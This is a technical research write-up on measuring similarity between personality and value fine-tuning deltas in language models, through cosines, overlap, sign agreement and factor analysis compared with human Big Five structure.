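Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two measures in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B separately on each of 15 player roles from nine text games, using 585 transcripts per role. They calculated overlap with k = 5 for the three MLP matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, 96 matrices in total.

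The average overlap was 0.406 between two roles in the same game and 0.239 between roles in different games. The overlap expected by chance was 0.0015 on average, or about 0.0020 for the gate and up matrices and 0.0005 for the wider down matrix. Even roles in different games overlapped about 160 times as much as chance, so an above-chance overlap is almost no help in judging how the games are related. The gap between 0.239 and 0.406 is more informative, because all 15 models learned from game transcripts with the same training settings, which could account for much of the 0.239.

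The same-game average was higher in all 96 places. This is weaker evidence than 96 independent confirmations, because every comparison uses the same models and only six of the games have two roles in the set. Momentè and colleagues also made the training data for paired roles by splitting game transcripts into each player's side of the conversation, so the overlap within a game may come from common vocabulary and formatting as much as from any shared skill.

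They list both measures for five pairs of roles. The cosines cover the whole network, while the overlaps cover only the MLP matrices.

| Pair of roles | Cosine | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing a grid for a partner to draw; asking whether two grids match | 0.129 | 0.447 |
| Giving clues in Taboo; guessing in Taboo | 0.074 | 0.357 |
| Describing a grid to draw; describing a grid to pick out | 0.023 | 0.165 |
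| Asking whether two grids match; picking out a described grid | 0.022 | 0.133 |
| Describing a grid to draw; picking out a described grid | 0.020 | 0.127 |

Cosine similarity and overlap rank the five pairs in the same order, so for these pairs overlap adds little information about which roles are most alike. It mainly shows that a pair can have a cosine as low as 0.02 and still overlap far more than expected by chance. The first row is uncertain because the most similar pair is the two roles of the grid-drawing game in the paper's text, but one role from that game and one from the matching game in its table.

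### Spectral analysis of merged models

*No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related measure, the subspace alignment ratio, in a study of CLIP image models. In each layer, the ratio is the length of one update's projection onto the leading left singular vectors of a second update, divided by the length of the first update before projection. The paper averages this ratio across layers. Strong directions in the projected update count for more than weak ones, and swapping the two updates can change the result.

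They compared each task's update with the merged update, the sum of all the tasks' updates. The ratios ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Tasks with higher ratios tended to keep more of their specialised models' accuracy gains after merging (correlation 0.88), whereas cosines had no clear correlation with the gains kept. The ratio was also higher for pairs of tasks within the digit and traffic sign group and within the satellite group, the same groups that Ilharco and colleagues had found with cosines.

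A ratio of 0.8 looks much higher than the overlaps between games partly because it is based on length, while they are based on squared length. It means that 64% of the squared length lies in the leading directions. Marczak and colleagues also used enough directions to reproduce the merged update to within 5% of its length, and that could take many directions. If it took half of all the available directions, a random update would have a ratio of about 0.71. Some alignment is also built in, because each task's update is one of the terms in the merged update.

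Their next experiment didn't depend on this scale because it replaced all the singular values of the merged update with their average, leaving the directions unchanged. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 75.4% to 90.6%. The weaker directions must therefore contain useful information about the tasks, although the very weakest contributed little. A global cosine depends mostly on the strongest directions and could easily miss this information. Marczak and colleagues tested only vision tasks, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with personality deltas.

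### Can one module identify a trait?

Claims that a trait "sits in" certain layers usually depend on finding a strong signal there. The 134-trait project tested how unusual such a signal is by trying to identify the Big Five dimension of each of 100 traits from one module of its delta at a time.

*Module holography* (2026), a page in the project's wiki, reports an average accuracy of 0.638 across the 248 modules, compared with 0.202 by chance. All the modules together reached 0.76. The two best single modules, the MLP's down matrix and an attention output matrix in layer 15, each reached 0.74, two traits out of 100 fewer than the full delta. The worst, part of a linear-attention block in layer 6, reached 0.43. MLP modules did slightly better than attention modules, as did later layers than earlier ones.

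Most modules identify personality with similar accuracy, but a researcher who tested only layer 15 would not see this and might conclude from its 74% accuracy that personality is located there. The best modules may lead only by chance. With 100 traits, an accuracy of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of 248 equally informative modules could plausibly reach 0.74. The module with an accuracy of 0.43 is probably less informative, because it is more than four standard errors below the average.

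According to the wiki, the trait is "smeared across all of them, redundantly". It is reasonable to conclude that every module contains information about the label, but this doesn't establish that every module helps produce the trait. All the modules are trained on the same text with the same loss, so each could retain traces of that text even if its changes don't affect the model's personality. Both ends of a dimension also count as the same class, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the topic. Repeating the test on the adapters with shuffled preferences would show how much of the accuracy comes from topic alone.

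The script for the test is missing from the project's repository, so others can't check which classifier the team used or how it separated training traits from test traits. The team also appears to have compressed each module to a 32 × 32 table. For the whole delta, cosines from these compressed versions correlate at 0.9996 with the exact ones, but the compression error is larger within one module and may have lowered the single-module accuracies. So the true gap between one module and all 248 could be smaller than 0.12.

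To show that a trait depends on certain layers, researchers would have to change those layers and measure behaviour. They could add only the layer-15 part of a delta to the starting model and, separately, add everything except that part to the same starting model. If the trait appeared only in the first case, that would be good evidence that it is localised to layer 15.

### Cosines between hidden states

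Sun and colleagues also compared hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from one layer to the next as it processes text. They gave two models the same input and calculated the cosine between the models' hidden states at each layer. Their cosines above 0.3 are instead between the ten deltas and involve no input text.

They made three comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Models compared | Input | Result |
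| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model and fine-tuned models | Personality questions | Cosine falls with depth, with larger and more varied drops after about layer 16 |
| Starting model prompted to have a personality, and fine-tuned models | Personality questions | Cosine stays above 0.90 at every layer |
| Starting model and fine-tuned models | School mathematics problems | No significant difference |

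Sun and colleagues conclude that deeper layers encode increasingly trait-specific features, but the decline in similarity between hidden states doesn't show that training changed the deeper layers' weights more. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a change in an early layer carries forward and can combine with later ones. Hidden states could drift further apart with depth even if training had changed every layer by the same amount. Measuring the length of each layer's delta would show where the weights changed most.

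The value above 0.90 isn't comparable with the deltas' 0.3 either, because hidden states include everything the model represents about the text, and most of that is the same in both models. The full weights in the three-weight example were nearly parallel because they were also mostly shared. Sun and colleagues take the high cosine as a sign that prompting and fine-tuning produce closely aligned traits. A better test would compare a model prompted to be extraverted with one fine-tuned to be neurotic. If that cosine were also above 0.90, the alignment would have little to do with the trait.

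The mathematics result illustrates how the two kinds of cosine differ. The weights and their deltas don't change with the input, but the deltas' effect on hidden states does. None of the three comparisons measures how similar one trait's effect is to another's. To measure that, researchers would have to subtract the starting model's hidden states from each fine-tuned model's, then calculate the cosine between the resulting shifts.

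## Counting the weights that move in the same direction

Sign agreement is the share of weights that two deltas move in the same direction, out of those that both changed. It counts each of these weights equally, whereas a cosine depends mostly on the weights that changed most. In the three-weight example, traits P and R agree on all three weights and have a cosine of 0.89. P and Q agree on only one of the three, although their cosine is 0.

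Two unrelated deltas should have the same sign at about 50% of weights, provided that increases and decreases are equally common. If each weight were an independent coin toss, this share would have a standard deviation of 1/(2√d) for d weights. With 8 billion weights, that is 0.0006 percentage points, so almost any real count would look highly significant.

This error bar is far too small because weights don't move independently. Training changes whole rows and columns of a matrix together. If the 8 billion weights moved in blocks of a million, and two deltas either agreed or disagreed on each whole block, there would be only 8,000 coin tosses. The standard deviation would then be 0.6 percentage points, a thousand times larger. A permutation test of the trait names avoids this problem.

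### From cosine to sign agreement

If the entries of two deltas are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, their cosine ρ determines how often the signs agree:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The formula comes from the angle θ between the deltas, where cos θ = ρ. Each pair of entries behaves like a random point in a plane, measured along two lines that are θ apart. The two measurements have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two wedges of width θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the 2π around the origin, so the signs disagree with probability θ/π. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 72.5 degrees, and 72.5/180 gives 40.3% disagreement, or 59.7% agreement.

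The table applies the formula to measured cosines. Most come from the 100-trait sweep and the 40-trait seed test. The last comes from *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), which trained separate models towards and away from helpfulness.

| Pair of deltas | Cosine | Agreement from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same trait, data in a new order | 0.855 | 82.6% |
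| Same Big Five dimension, same end | 0.450 | 64.9% |
| Different dimensions | 0.095 | 53.0% |
| Same trait, new initialisation seed | 0.018 | 50.6% |
| Same dimension, opposite ends | −0.209 | 43.3% |
| More helpful and less helpful | −0.711 | 24.8% |

Even the helpfulness deltas, which are clear opposites, should move about a quarter of the weights in the same direction.

For small cosines, sign agreement differs from 50% by about a third of the cosine, which gives a more realistic error bar. In stage one of the 134-trait project, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.167, so sign agreement should have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across pairs.

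Counting signs adds information to the cosine only when the count departs from the formula. Take two invented pairs of deltas in which 1% of the weights changed ten times as much as the rest, and so account for about half of the squared length. In the first pair, the deltas are identical on the weights with large changes and unrelated elsewhere, so 50.5% of the signs agree. In the second, they are identical on the weights with small changes and unrelated elsewhere, so 99.5% agree. Both pairs have a cosine of about 0.5, for which the formula gives 67%. Agreement well below the formula's value therefore suggests that a few large changes account for most of the cosine, and agreement well above it suggests a broad pattern of small changes.

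Differences between layers can also make sign agreement depart from the value implied by the global cosine. If the layers in the earlier four-layer example had equally many weights, sign agreement would be 55.1%, whereas the global cosine of 0.03 implies 51.0%. Layers that changed by different amounts don't cause this gap if their cosines are the same.

Khan, R and P (2026) tested the formula in *Altair-Nidhogg* on a 421-million-weight model that chooses between given answers. They fine-tuned several specialists, for instance to resist injected instructions or to handle long inputs. They subtracted a plain fine-tune from each specialist, rather than the starting weights. For pairs of specialists, the changes had the same sign in 66.5% of the weights that both had changed, close to the 65.0% that the formula gives for their cosines.

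Khan and colleagues attribute this apparent cooperation between specialists to the subtraction. When they subtracted the same plain fine-tune from two others that differed only in seed, the results had a cosine of 0.50. Subtracting a single control delta from every trait delta has the same effect, so after either subtraction about 67% of weights would agree in sign by chance, rather than 50%.

### Four values at once

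Nobody seems to have published sign agreement for personality or value deltas. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, come closest, but they compared gradients, which show the direction training would first move the weights, not where the weights end up.

They used Qwen2.5-7B and four values (instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness), with 128 pairs of replies for each value. The six cosines between pairs of gradients ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 and averaged 0.51. Yet for about 71% of the attention weights they examined, the four gradients did not all have the same sign.

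The 71% sounds like widespread conflict, but the chance level is no longer 50%. Four unrelated gradients all have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, so they would fail to be unanimous on 87.5% of the weights. If the entries were jointly Gaussian and every cosine were 0.5, the figure would be 60%. (Each gradient could then be written as its own random number minus a common one, and the signs all match only when the common number is the smallest or largest of the five.)

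The measured sign agreement of 71% is higher than chance but lower than the cosines suggest, possibly because large entries contribute more to the cosine than they would in Gaussian data. Kim and Lee caution that the disagreement doesn't show that improving one value must harm another. All six cosines are positive, so there is a direction that improves all four values, at least for small steps.

Conflict among several deltas also tends to rise as their cosines fall. *PACT* (2026) trained separate LoRA adapters on different diagnostic strategies and kept the largest 50% of entries in each product BA. As the mean cosine between adapters fell from 0.61 to 0.18 during training, the share of remaining weights where at least one adapter's change had the opposite sign from the majority rose from 19.8% to 38.0%.

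### The sign step in TIES-Merging

Sign counts became common through model merging. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, argued that simple averaging loses information when deltas push the same weight in opposite directions. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep the largest 20% of entries in each delta and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and choose the sign of the total.
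3. Average only the entries with that sign, ignoring the zeros.

If the remaining entries for one weight are 3, −1 and −1, their total is 1, so the method chooses the positive sign and changes the merged weight by 3. A plain average would change it by 0.33. The sign depends on the total size of the entries in each direction, so it is positive here even though two of the three deltas are negative.

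Yadav and colleagues also tested which signs matter for performance. They took models trained on eleven tasks with a method that rescales activations, and reversed the signs of some entries at random. Performance fell steadily as they reversed more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries, while reversing the others had little effect. This is a good reason to look at large entries separately, although nobody appears to have repeated the test with personality deltas.

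The sign step reduces conflict in a merge by preventing large changes from cancelling, whatever caused them to agree or disagree. It is not meant to show that traits share structure. Two deltas could have little conflict only because they came from the same recipe. Conflict doesn't show that tasks differ either, since Yadav and colleagues found a similar amount among ten models trained on the *same* task. They suspect that a large network can learn one task through many sets of weights.

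*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) lists conflict as one of several causes that can spoil a merge. Another is that one adapter changes the activations the other depends on, even when the two are nearly orthogonal. Sun and colleagues used TIES-Merging to combine their personality deltas but based their claim of overlap on cosines.

### Signs among the largest weights

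Researchers can adapt this approach to compare traits by keeping only the fraction k of weights that changed most in each delta. The overlap between the two sets shows how far the deltas change the same weights, and the share of matching signs within the overlap shows how often they change those weights in the same direction.

If the two sets are unrelated, a weight has probability k of being in each, so the expected overlap is k² of all weights. At k = 20%, that is 4% of all weights, or a fifth of each set.

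Sign agreement inside the overlap is usually much higher than over all weights. For jointly Gaussian entries and k = 20%, the values are:

| Cosine | Agreement over all weights | Overlap, share of all weights | Agreement inside the overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 4.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.10 | 53.2% | 4.1% | 65.0% |
| 0.30 | 59.7% | 4.9% | 87.8% |
| 0.45 | 64.9% | 6.1% | 96.3% |

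In Gaussian data, a cosine of 0.3 is enough to produce 88% agreement inside the overlap. At small cosines, restricting the count to the overlap makes the departure from 50% about five times larger, but it also leaves only 4% of the weights, which makes the naive error bar five times larger. So the restricted count is more informative only if the large entries contain more of the signal than they would in Gaussian data.

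Khan and colleagues found that 88.4% of the weights whose changes were in the top 20% by size in both deltas moved in the same direction, and compared this with a chance level of 50%. A better comparison is the 96.3% that a cosine of 0.45 implies. The measured value is probably lower because the model's output modules contain 6% of the weights but about half of the squared change. Even ordinary changes in these modules are large enough to reach the top 20%, so the selection is less strict there.

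The overlap expected by chance also rises if both training runs change some weights much more than others in the same places. If both runs barely changed the same half of the weights, the largest 20% of each delta would all come from the other half and take up 40% of it. The chance overlap would then be 0.4² × 0.5 = 8% of all weights, twice the usual 4%. Choosing the largest 20% within each matrix removes most of this effect.

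### Unchanged weights and rounding

Weights that didn't change have no sign in the delta, so the result can depend on how researchers count them. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared a delta from supervised fine-tuning with one from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two had opposite signs on 44.91% of the weights, which the paper describes as severe interference. However, chance alone would give 50% if every weight had changed in both deltas. If a tenth of the weights were unchanged in at least one delta and still counted in the total, chance would give 45%, almost exactly the reported figure.

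Yuan and colleagues also report that keeping only the largest 10% of the supervised delta reduced the conflict from 48.33% to 7.1%. Both figures are shares of the largest 10% of the reinforcement learning delta, including any weights that were cut from the supervised delta. After that cut, two unrelated sets would overlap on only a tenth of those weights and have opposite signs on 5%. So the fall mainly reflects a smaller overlap, and doesn't show whether the signs within it agree.

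The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found less sign conflict between models trained with reinforcement learning than between those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and concluded that their updates were more compatible. However, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning leaves many more weights unchanged. If the count included those weights, they could explain some of the difference.

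Many weights appear unchanged because of rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with gaps between the numbers it can represent. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight disappears. For example, a weight of 0.02 needs to change by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes.

The loss is worst when the training program keeps no higher-precision copy of the weights, because rounding can then erase small changes at every step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) found that, in robot-control models trained this way, rounding erased 79–99% of the updates in a step at a learning rate of 0.0001, and at least 96% at 0.00001. If the program keeps a higher-precision copy and rounds only when saving the model, far more of the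 total change survives. In Khan and colleagues' fine-tunes, about 15% of the weights were identical to the starting weights.

Rounding a finished model's weights can reduce a change to zero but can't reverse its sign, so researchers should treat unchanged weights as missing data. *The Path Not Taken* warns against using one fixed threshold to decide which weights changed, because the gaps between representable values are wider for larger weights. These wider gaps can also inflate the overlap between deltas. A change to a large weight must be at least one gap in size to be recorded, so the largest recorded changes in every delta may be concentrated in the same large weights.

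With LoRA, researchers can avoid this by calculating BA at higher precision instead of subtracting saved models. Rounding can also affect behaviour. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) merged 51 adapters into bfloat16 weights, and only three of the merged models met its preset standard for matching the unmerged version. Sign counts take more computation than cosines because they require every entry of BA.

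### Seeds and shared components

The initialisation seed affects LoRA signs as much as cosines, so agreement near 50% means little unless the adapters started from the same seed.

A shared component has the opposite effect, raising agreement for every pair. For stage two of the 134-trait project, the formula gives 54.6% agreement between trait deltas and 53.8% between trait deltas and neutral controls.

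## Comparing weight-space structure with human traits and values

Cosines and sign counts compare deltas with each other. To claim that a set of deltas is arranged like human personality, researchers also need human data for comparison. The simplest is the table of correlations between the Big Five traits in people.

### What human correlations measure

Psychologists give a questionnaire to many people and score each person on the Big Five traits. The correlation between two traits, such as Extraversion and Conscientiousness, shows whether people who score above average on one also tend to score above average on the other. Meta-analyses pool the ten pairwise correlations over many samples. When Neuroticism is reversed to give Emotional Stability, the correlations are usually positive and small to moderate.

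Psychologists disagree about why the Big Five traits correlate. Some think the correlations reflect broader factors. In the best-known version, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability form one factor, often called Stability, while Extraversion and Openness form another, called Plasticity. Some go further and propose a single general factor of personality.

Others attribute much of the correlation to evaluative bias. Each of the five scales has a more desirable end, and people who describe themselves favourably tend to do so on all five. This would produce positive correlations even if the traits were otherwise unrelated. Both explanations could be partly right. A language model could learn either pattern from human writing, because writers describe traits that really go together and also tend to give likeable characters every virtue.

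A cosine between two deltas differs from these correlations, although the formulas are similar. A correlation is the cosine between two centred lists of scores with one entry per person, whereas a delta has one entry per weight. Fine-tuning one model towards each trait doesn't produce a population of people or models whose scores could be correlated.

The two quantities coincide in one idealised case. Suppose that a model's score on trait i is a linear function of its weights, gᵢ · θ, and that a population of models has weights θ with covariance matrix Σ. The correlation between the scores on traits i and j is then

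gᵢᵀΣgⱼ / √(gᵢᵀΣgᵢ · gⱼᵀΣgⱼ).

If every weight varies independently and with the same variance, Σ cancels and the correlation is the cosine between gᵢ and gⱼ. If training also moves the weights along gᵢ to raise trait i, the correlation equals the cosine between the two deltas. A cosine therefore corresponds to the correlation in a hypothetical population of models whose weights differ at random. People differ because of their genes, upbringing and circumstances, so there is no strong reason to expect the ten correlations between human traits to match the ten cosines.

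If the cosine similarities between deltas resembled the correlations between human traits and values, this would suggest that training a model towards one trait also changes the model in ways that fit the traits that accompany that one in people. It would not show that the model's traits have the same causes as human traits, or that the model has a personality in the human sense. A mismatch would not show that the deltas lack structure.

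*Persona Cartography* includes an analysis closer to the human studies, with conversations in place of people. Baines and colleagues generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying the simulated user and the scenario. They had the model answer 72 forced-choice questions at the end of each conversation and factor-analyzed the answers. They found four factors, which they named Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution. None obviously matches a Big Five trait, although this may partly reflect the choice of questions.

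Correlations between human traits can also carry over to deltas through the way researchers divide their data. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* describes adapters trained on interview participants split into thirds on each trait, so each participant belongs to one group per trait. If two traits were uncorrelated, a third of the people in the top group for one would also be in the top group for the other. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.4, about half would be. Adapters for correlated traits therefore share more training interviews, which could make their deltas similar even if the model learned nothing about personality.

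### Ten cosines against ten correlations

For a direct comparison, researchers need one signed axis per trait. They can obtain it by subtracting the suppressor's delta from the amplifier's, provided both started from the same initialisation seed. If all the deltas are about equally long, the cosine between two axes follows from the ordinary cosines, written here as c:

cos(axis₁, axis₂) = [c(A₁, A₂) + c(S₁, S₂) − c(A₁, S₂) − c(S₁, A₂)] / [2√((1 − c(A₁, S₁))(1 − c(A₂, S₂)))],

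where A stands for an amplifier and S for a suppressor. Suppose that two amplifiers have a cosine of 0.30, their suppressors 0.20, and the two mixed pairs 0.05 and −0.05. If each amplifier has a cosine of −0.20 with its own suppressor, the axes have a cosine of 0.50/2.4, or 0.21.

The axes must also point the same way as the human scales. If one table uses Neuroticism and the other Emotional Stability, four of the ten trait pairs have the wrong sign. Reversing Neuroticism in both tables is safest, as the activation data below show.

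The last step is to correlate the ten cosines with the ten corresponding values from human data. Even if the pairs were independent, r would have to exceed 0.63 to reach p = 0.05. They aren't independent, because each trait appears in four of them. A permutation test over the 120 possible orderings of the traits accounts for this dependence, but five traits are still a very small sample.

### Trait vectors in activation space

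*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes complete tables of this kind for trait vectors in activation space. The paper is mainly about how personas affect safety, but it also compares the vectors with one another in four models. Each vector is the average difference in activations over 200 pairs of high-trait and low-trait texts, so it is already a signed axis.

They describe the traits as weakly correlated on average, with a mean cosine of 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 for Gemma-3-27B. But these averages are low mainly because Neuroticism is not reversed, so its negative cosines cancel many of the positive ones. The table below shows the cosines with Neuroticism reversed.

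| Pair of traits | Same broad factor in people? | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness, Conscientiousness | Yes | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability | Yes | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Agreeableness, Emotional Stability | Yes | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Extraversion, Openness | Yes | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
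| Openness, Conscientiousness | No | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Openness, Agreeableness | No | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Openness, Emotional Stability | No | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion, Conscientiousness | No | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion, Agreeableness | No | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion, Emotional Stability | No | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

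When Neuroticism is reversed so that all traits are keyed consistently, the averages are between 0.24 and 0.47, and the order of the models changes. Qwen3.5-9B's traits appeared more entangled than Qwen3.5-27B's before the reversal (0.215 against 0.146), but the larger model has the higher average after it.

Keying also affects how closely the models seem to agree. Li and colleagues correlated the ten cosines between each pair of models and found values from 0.90 to 0.99, which they interpret as evidence that the geometry is preserved across architectures. With Neuroticism reversed, the correlations range from 0.49 to 0.90, and two of the six fall below 0.63. The original correlations are so high largely because, in every model, the cosines for trait pairs that include Neuroticism are nearly all negative and the others are all positive. A comparison with human data would be inflated in the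 same way if both tables left Neuroticism unreversed.

Of the 40 cosines, 39 are positive, as the human correlations usually are, but the division into Stability and Plasticity hardly appears. The mean cosine for pairs of traits within the same broad factor is higher than for other pairs by 0.06 in Llama and by 0.01 in Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B, and lower by 0.04 in Qwen3.5-9B. In three of the four models, Openness is closer to Agreeableness and Conscientiousness than to Extraversion. A general tendency for desirable traits to go together would explain the positive cosines without any more detailed resemblance to the structure of human traits.

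These values are also averages over many layers. *Persona Non Grata* found that the mean cosine between traits fell by about 0.11 from early to late layers in Llama, but by only 0.02 in Gemma. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the cosine between one pair of vectors that control tone could range from near zero to strongly negative, depending on the layer. The averages may therefore not match the structure of any single layer.

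Other activation studies seem to disagree about whether Big Five vectors overlap. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports "substantial cosine overlap" between trait vectors in Llama and Mistral models and attributes it to correlations in the training data. *PERSONA* calls the Big Five directions approximately orthogonal, but its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports nearly orthogonal Big Five vectors in three model families, with an effective rank of 97–99%.

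Part of this disagreement may come from the measure. Effective rank has several definitions, and a common one uses the entropy of the singular values. For five vectors with equal pairwise cosines, that version gives about 99% when the cosines are 0.15 and 97% when they are nearly 0.3. Vectors can therefore have a nearly full effective rank and still overlap as much as Llama's do in the table. Different texts and layers could account for the rest of the disagreement. The same study found an effective rank of only 85% for a more loosely chosen set of traits, and concluded that independence depends mainly on how a framework defines its traits. If so, low cosines between the Big Five partly reflect psychologists' effort to keep the scales distinct.

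### A hundred adjectives instead of five traits

Ten numbers can't establish much, so the 134-trait project and its predecessor used many adjectives per dimension. With twenty markers for each Big Five trait, researchers can look for the five dimensions in the deltas instead of assuming them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the average from the deltas and calculate the cosine between every pair of adjectives. This table takes the place of a human correlation matrix.
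2. Replace each 1 on the diagonal with the adjective's communality, an estimate of how much of its variation it shares with the others. The analysis then ignores variation specific to one adjective.
3. Extract a chosen number of factors. Each adjective gets a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related.
4. Rotate the factors so that each adjective loads mainly on one. The project used oblimin, a rotation that allows factors to correlate.

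Researchers then compare each column of loadings with a target. The target for Extraversion is 1 for words at its high end, −1 for words at its low end and 0 for all other words. Tucker's congruence between loadings x and target y is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²),

which is the cosine formula applied to loadings. By convention, 0.85 is a fair match and 0.95 means that two factors are equivalent. The square of φ is the share of the factor's squared loadings that lies along the target, so a congruence of 0.85 corresponds to 72% and one of 0.50 to only 25%.

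The table gives the best congruence for each target. The Qwen2.5-3B values are from *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, and the others are from the persona-curvature wiki. The last two columns come from the control adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, which the team trained on shuffled preferences or under the wrong trait names.

| Target | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Shuffled preferences | Wrong names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
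| Extraversion | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Emotional Stability | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Intellect | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

In both models, each of the five factors is the best match for a different target, but none reaches a congruence of 0.85. The congruences are far above the controls', so the deltas are related to the Big Five. However, even the best-matching factor in Qwen3.5-4B has less than half of its squared loadings along its target.

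The threshold may be a little strict for this comparison. It was designed for judging whether two sets of measured loadings match, whereas these targets are idealised patterns of 1, −1 and 0. Human loadings wouldn't match them perfectly either, since many adjectives relate to more than one trait. Scoring human ratings of the same adjectives against the same targets would give a realistic maximum.

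The 34 extra words in Qwen3.5-4B may also lower its congruences. Their value is 0 in every target, so if the calculation includes their loadings in the factor's length, they reduce φ even if the loadings of the 100 markers stay the same. If the extra words' loadings are typically as large as the markers', they reduce φ by about 14%, and excluding them would raise the best congruence from 0.68 to 0.79. This could explain part of the gap between the two models, which also differ in their training pipelines.

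### Which factors appeared

The team named the Qwen3.5-4B factors Warmth, Competence, Fearful withdrawal, Arousal and Imagination. Warmth, Competence and Imagination correspond to Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Intellect. The other two divide Extraversion and Emotional Stability differently from the human scales. According to *Personality in weight space*, Fearful withdrawal has a congruence of 0.41 with Emotional Stability and 0.34 with Extraversion, while Arousal has 0.54 with Extraversion and −0.35 with Emotional Stability. (The sign of a factor is arbitrary, and here the calm end of Fearful withdrawal is positive.)

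The project's interpretation of the two factors as a rotation of the human pair is plausible, but rotation explains only some of the mismatch. If the two columns of loadings are roughly orthogonal, the best mixture of them would have a congruence of √(0.34² + 0.54²) = 0.64 with Extraversion and √(0.41² + 0.35²) = 0.54 with Emotional Stability, both still well below 0.85.

A later experiment found a similar division. The team trained ten new adapters on the Big Five constitutions from *Persona Cartography*, using the same recipe and starting values as the original 134. The high and low Extraversion adapters were closest to Arousal, with cosines of 0.61 and −0.62 respectively, and both Agreeableness adapters were closest to Warmth. High Neuroticism was closest to Fearful withdrawal, but low Neuroticism was closest to the quiet end of Arousal (−0.44), so the two ends of the human Neuroticism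 scale don't correspond to the two ends of a single factor.

The number of factors is partly a choice. Researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data with the same number of variables and respondents. Deltas have no respondents, so the team had to choose a number to use as the sample size. For Qwen3.5-4B, the method retains five factors at a sample size of 150, nine at 1,528 and fourteen at 20,000. The project's main reference value was 1,528, an effective dimension taken from earlier work. However, it extracted five factors to compare them with the Big Five, so the number of factors is not evidence for a five-factor structure.

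The earlier sweep retained seven factors at the same reference value. The two extra factors separated the high and low ends of Conscientiousness and of Extraversion. On average, the five factors did not capture 47% of an adjective's variance. Noise from retraining on reordered data would account for about 17% of the total variance, so roughly 63% of the uncaptured variance seems to be repeatable and specific to the adjective.

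### Factors in the control adapters

For the shuffled adapters, parallel analysis retained no factors at the reference sample size, and the average communality was 0.01, versus 0.32 for the real adapters. But at an assumed sample size of 20,000, it retained ten factors. With a large enough assumed sample, parallel analysis counts even tiny departures from zero correlation as factors, so a retained factor means little unless the assumed size is reasonable.

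The adapters with wrong names had eight factors and an average communality of 0.32, but the factors didn't match the labels. Chance is enough to explain their congruences. If 100 loadings are unrelated to a target, their congruence with it has a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1 and an average absolute value of 0.08. The averages over all 25 combinations of factor and target were 0.080 for the shuffled adapters, 0.097 for those with wrong names and 0.199 for the real ones.

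When the team relabelled the wrongly named adapters according to their training data, the original five factors reappeared with congruences between 0.98 and 1.00. This confirms that the mismatch came from the names. But it is only weak evidence of replication, because these adapters are near-copies of the real ones.

### A first component about good and bad traits

The Qwen2.5-3B deltas contain a close parallel to the disputed general factor in human personality. Their unrotated first principal component separates desirable from undesirable traits, with words such as "unintelligent", "sloppy" and "careless" at one end and "steady", "helpful" and "conscientious" at the other. It explains 22.8% of the variance and has cosines of 0.87 with the average direction for Conscientiousness, 0.82 with Intellect and 0.59 with Agreeableness.

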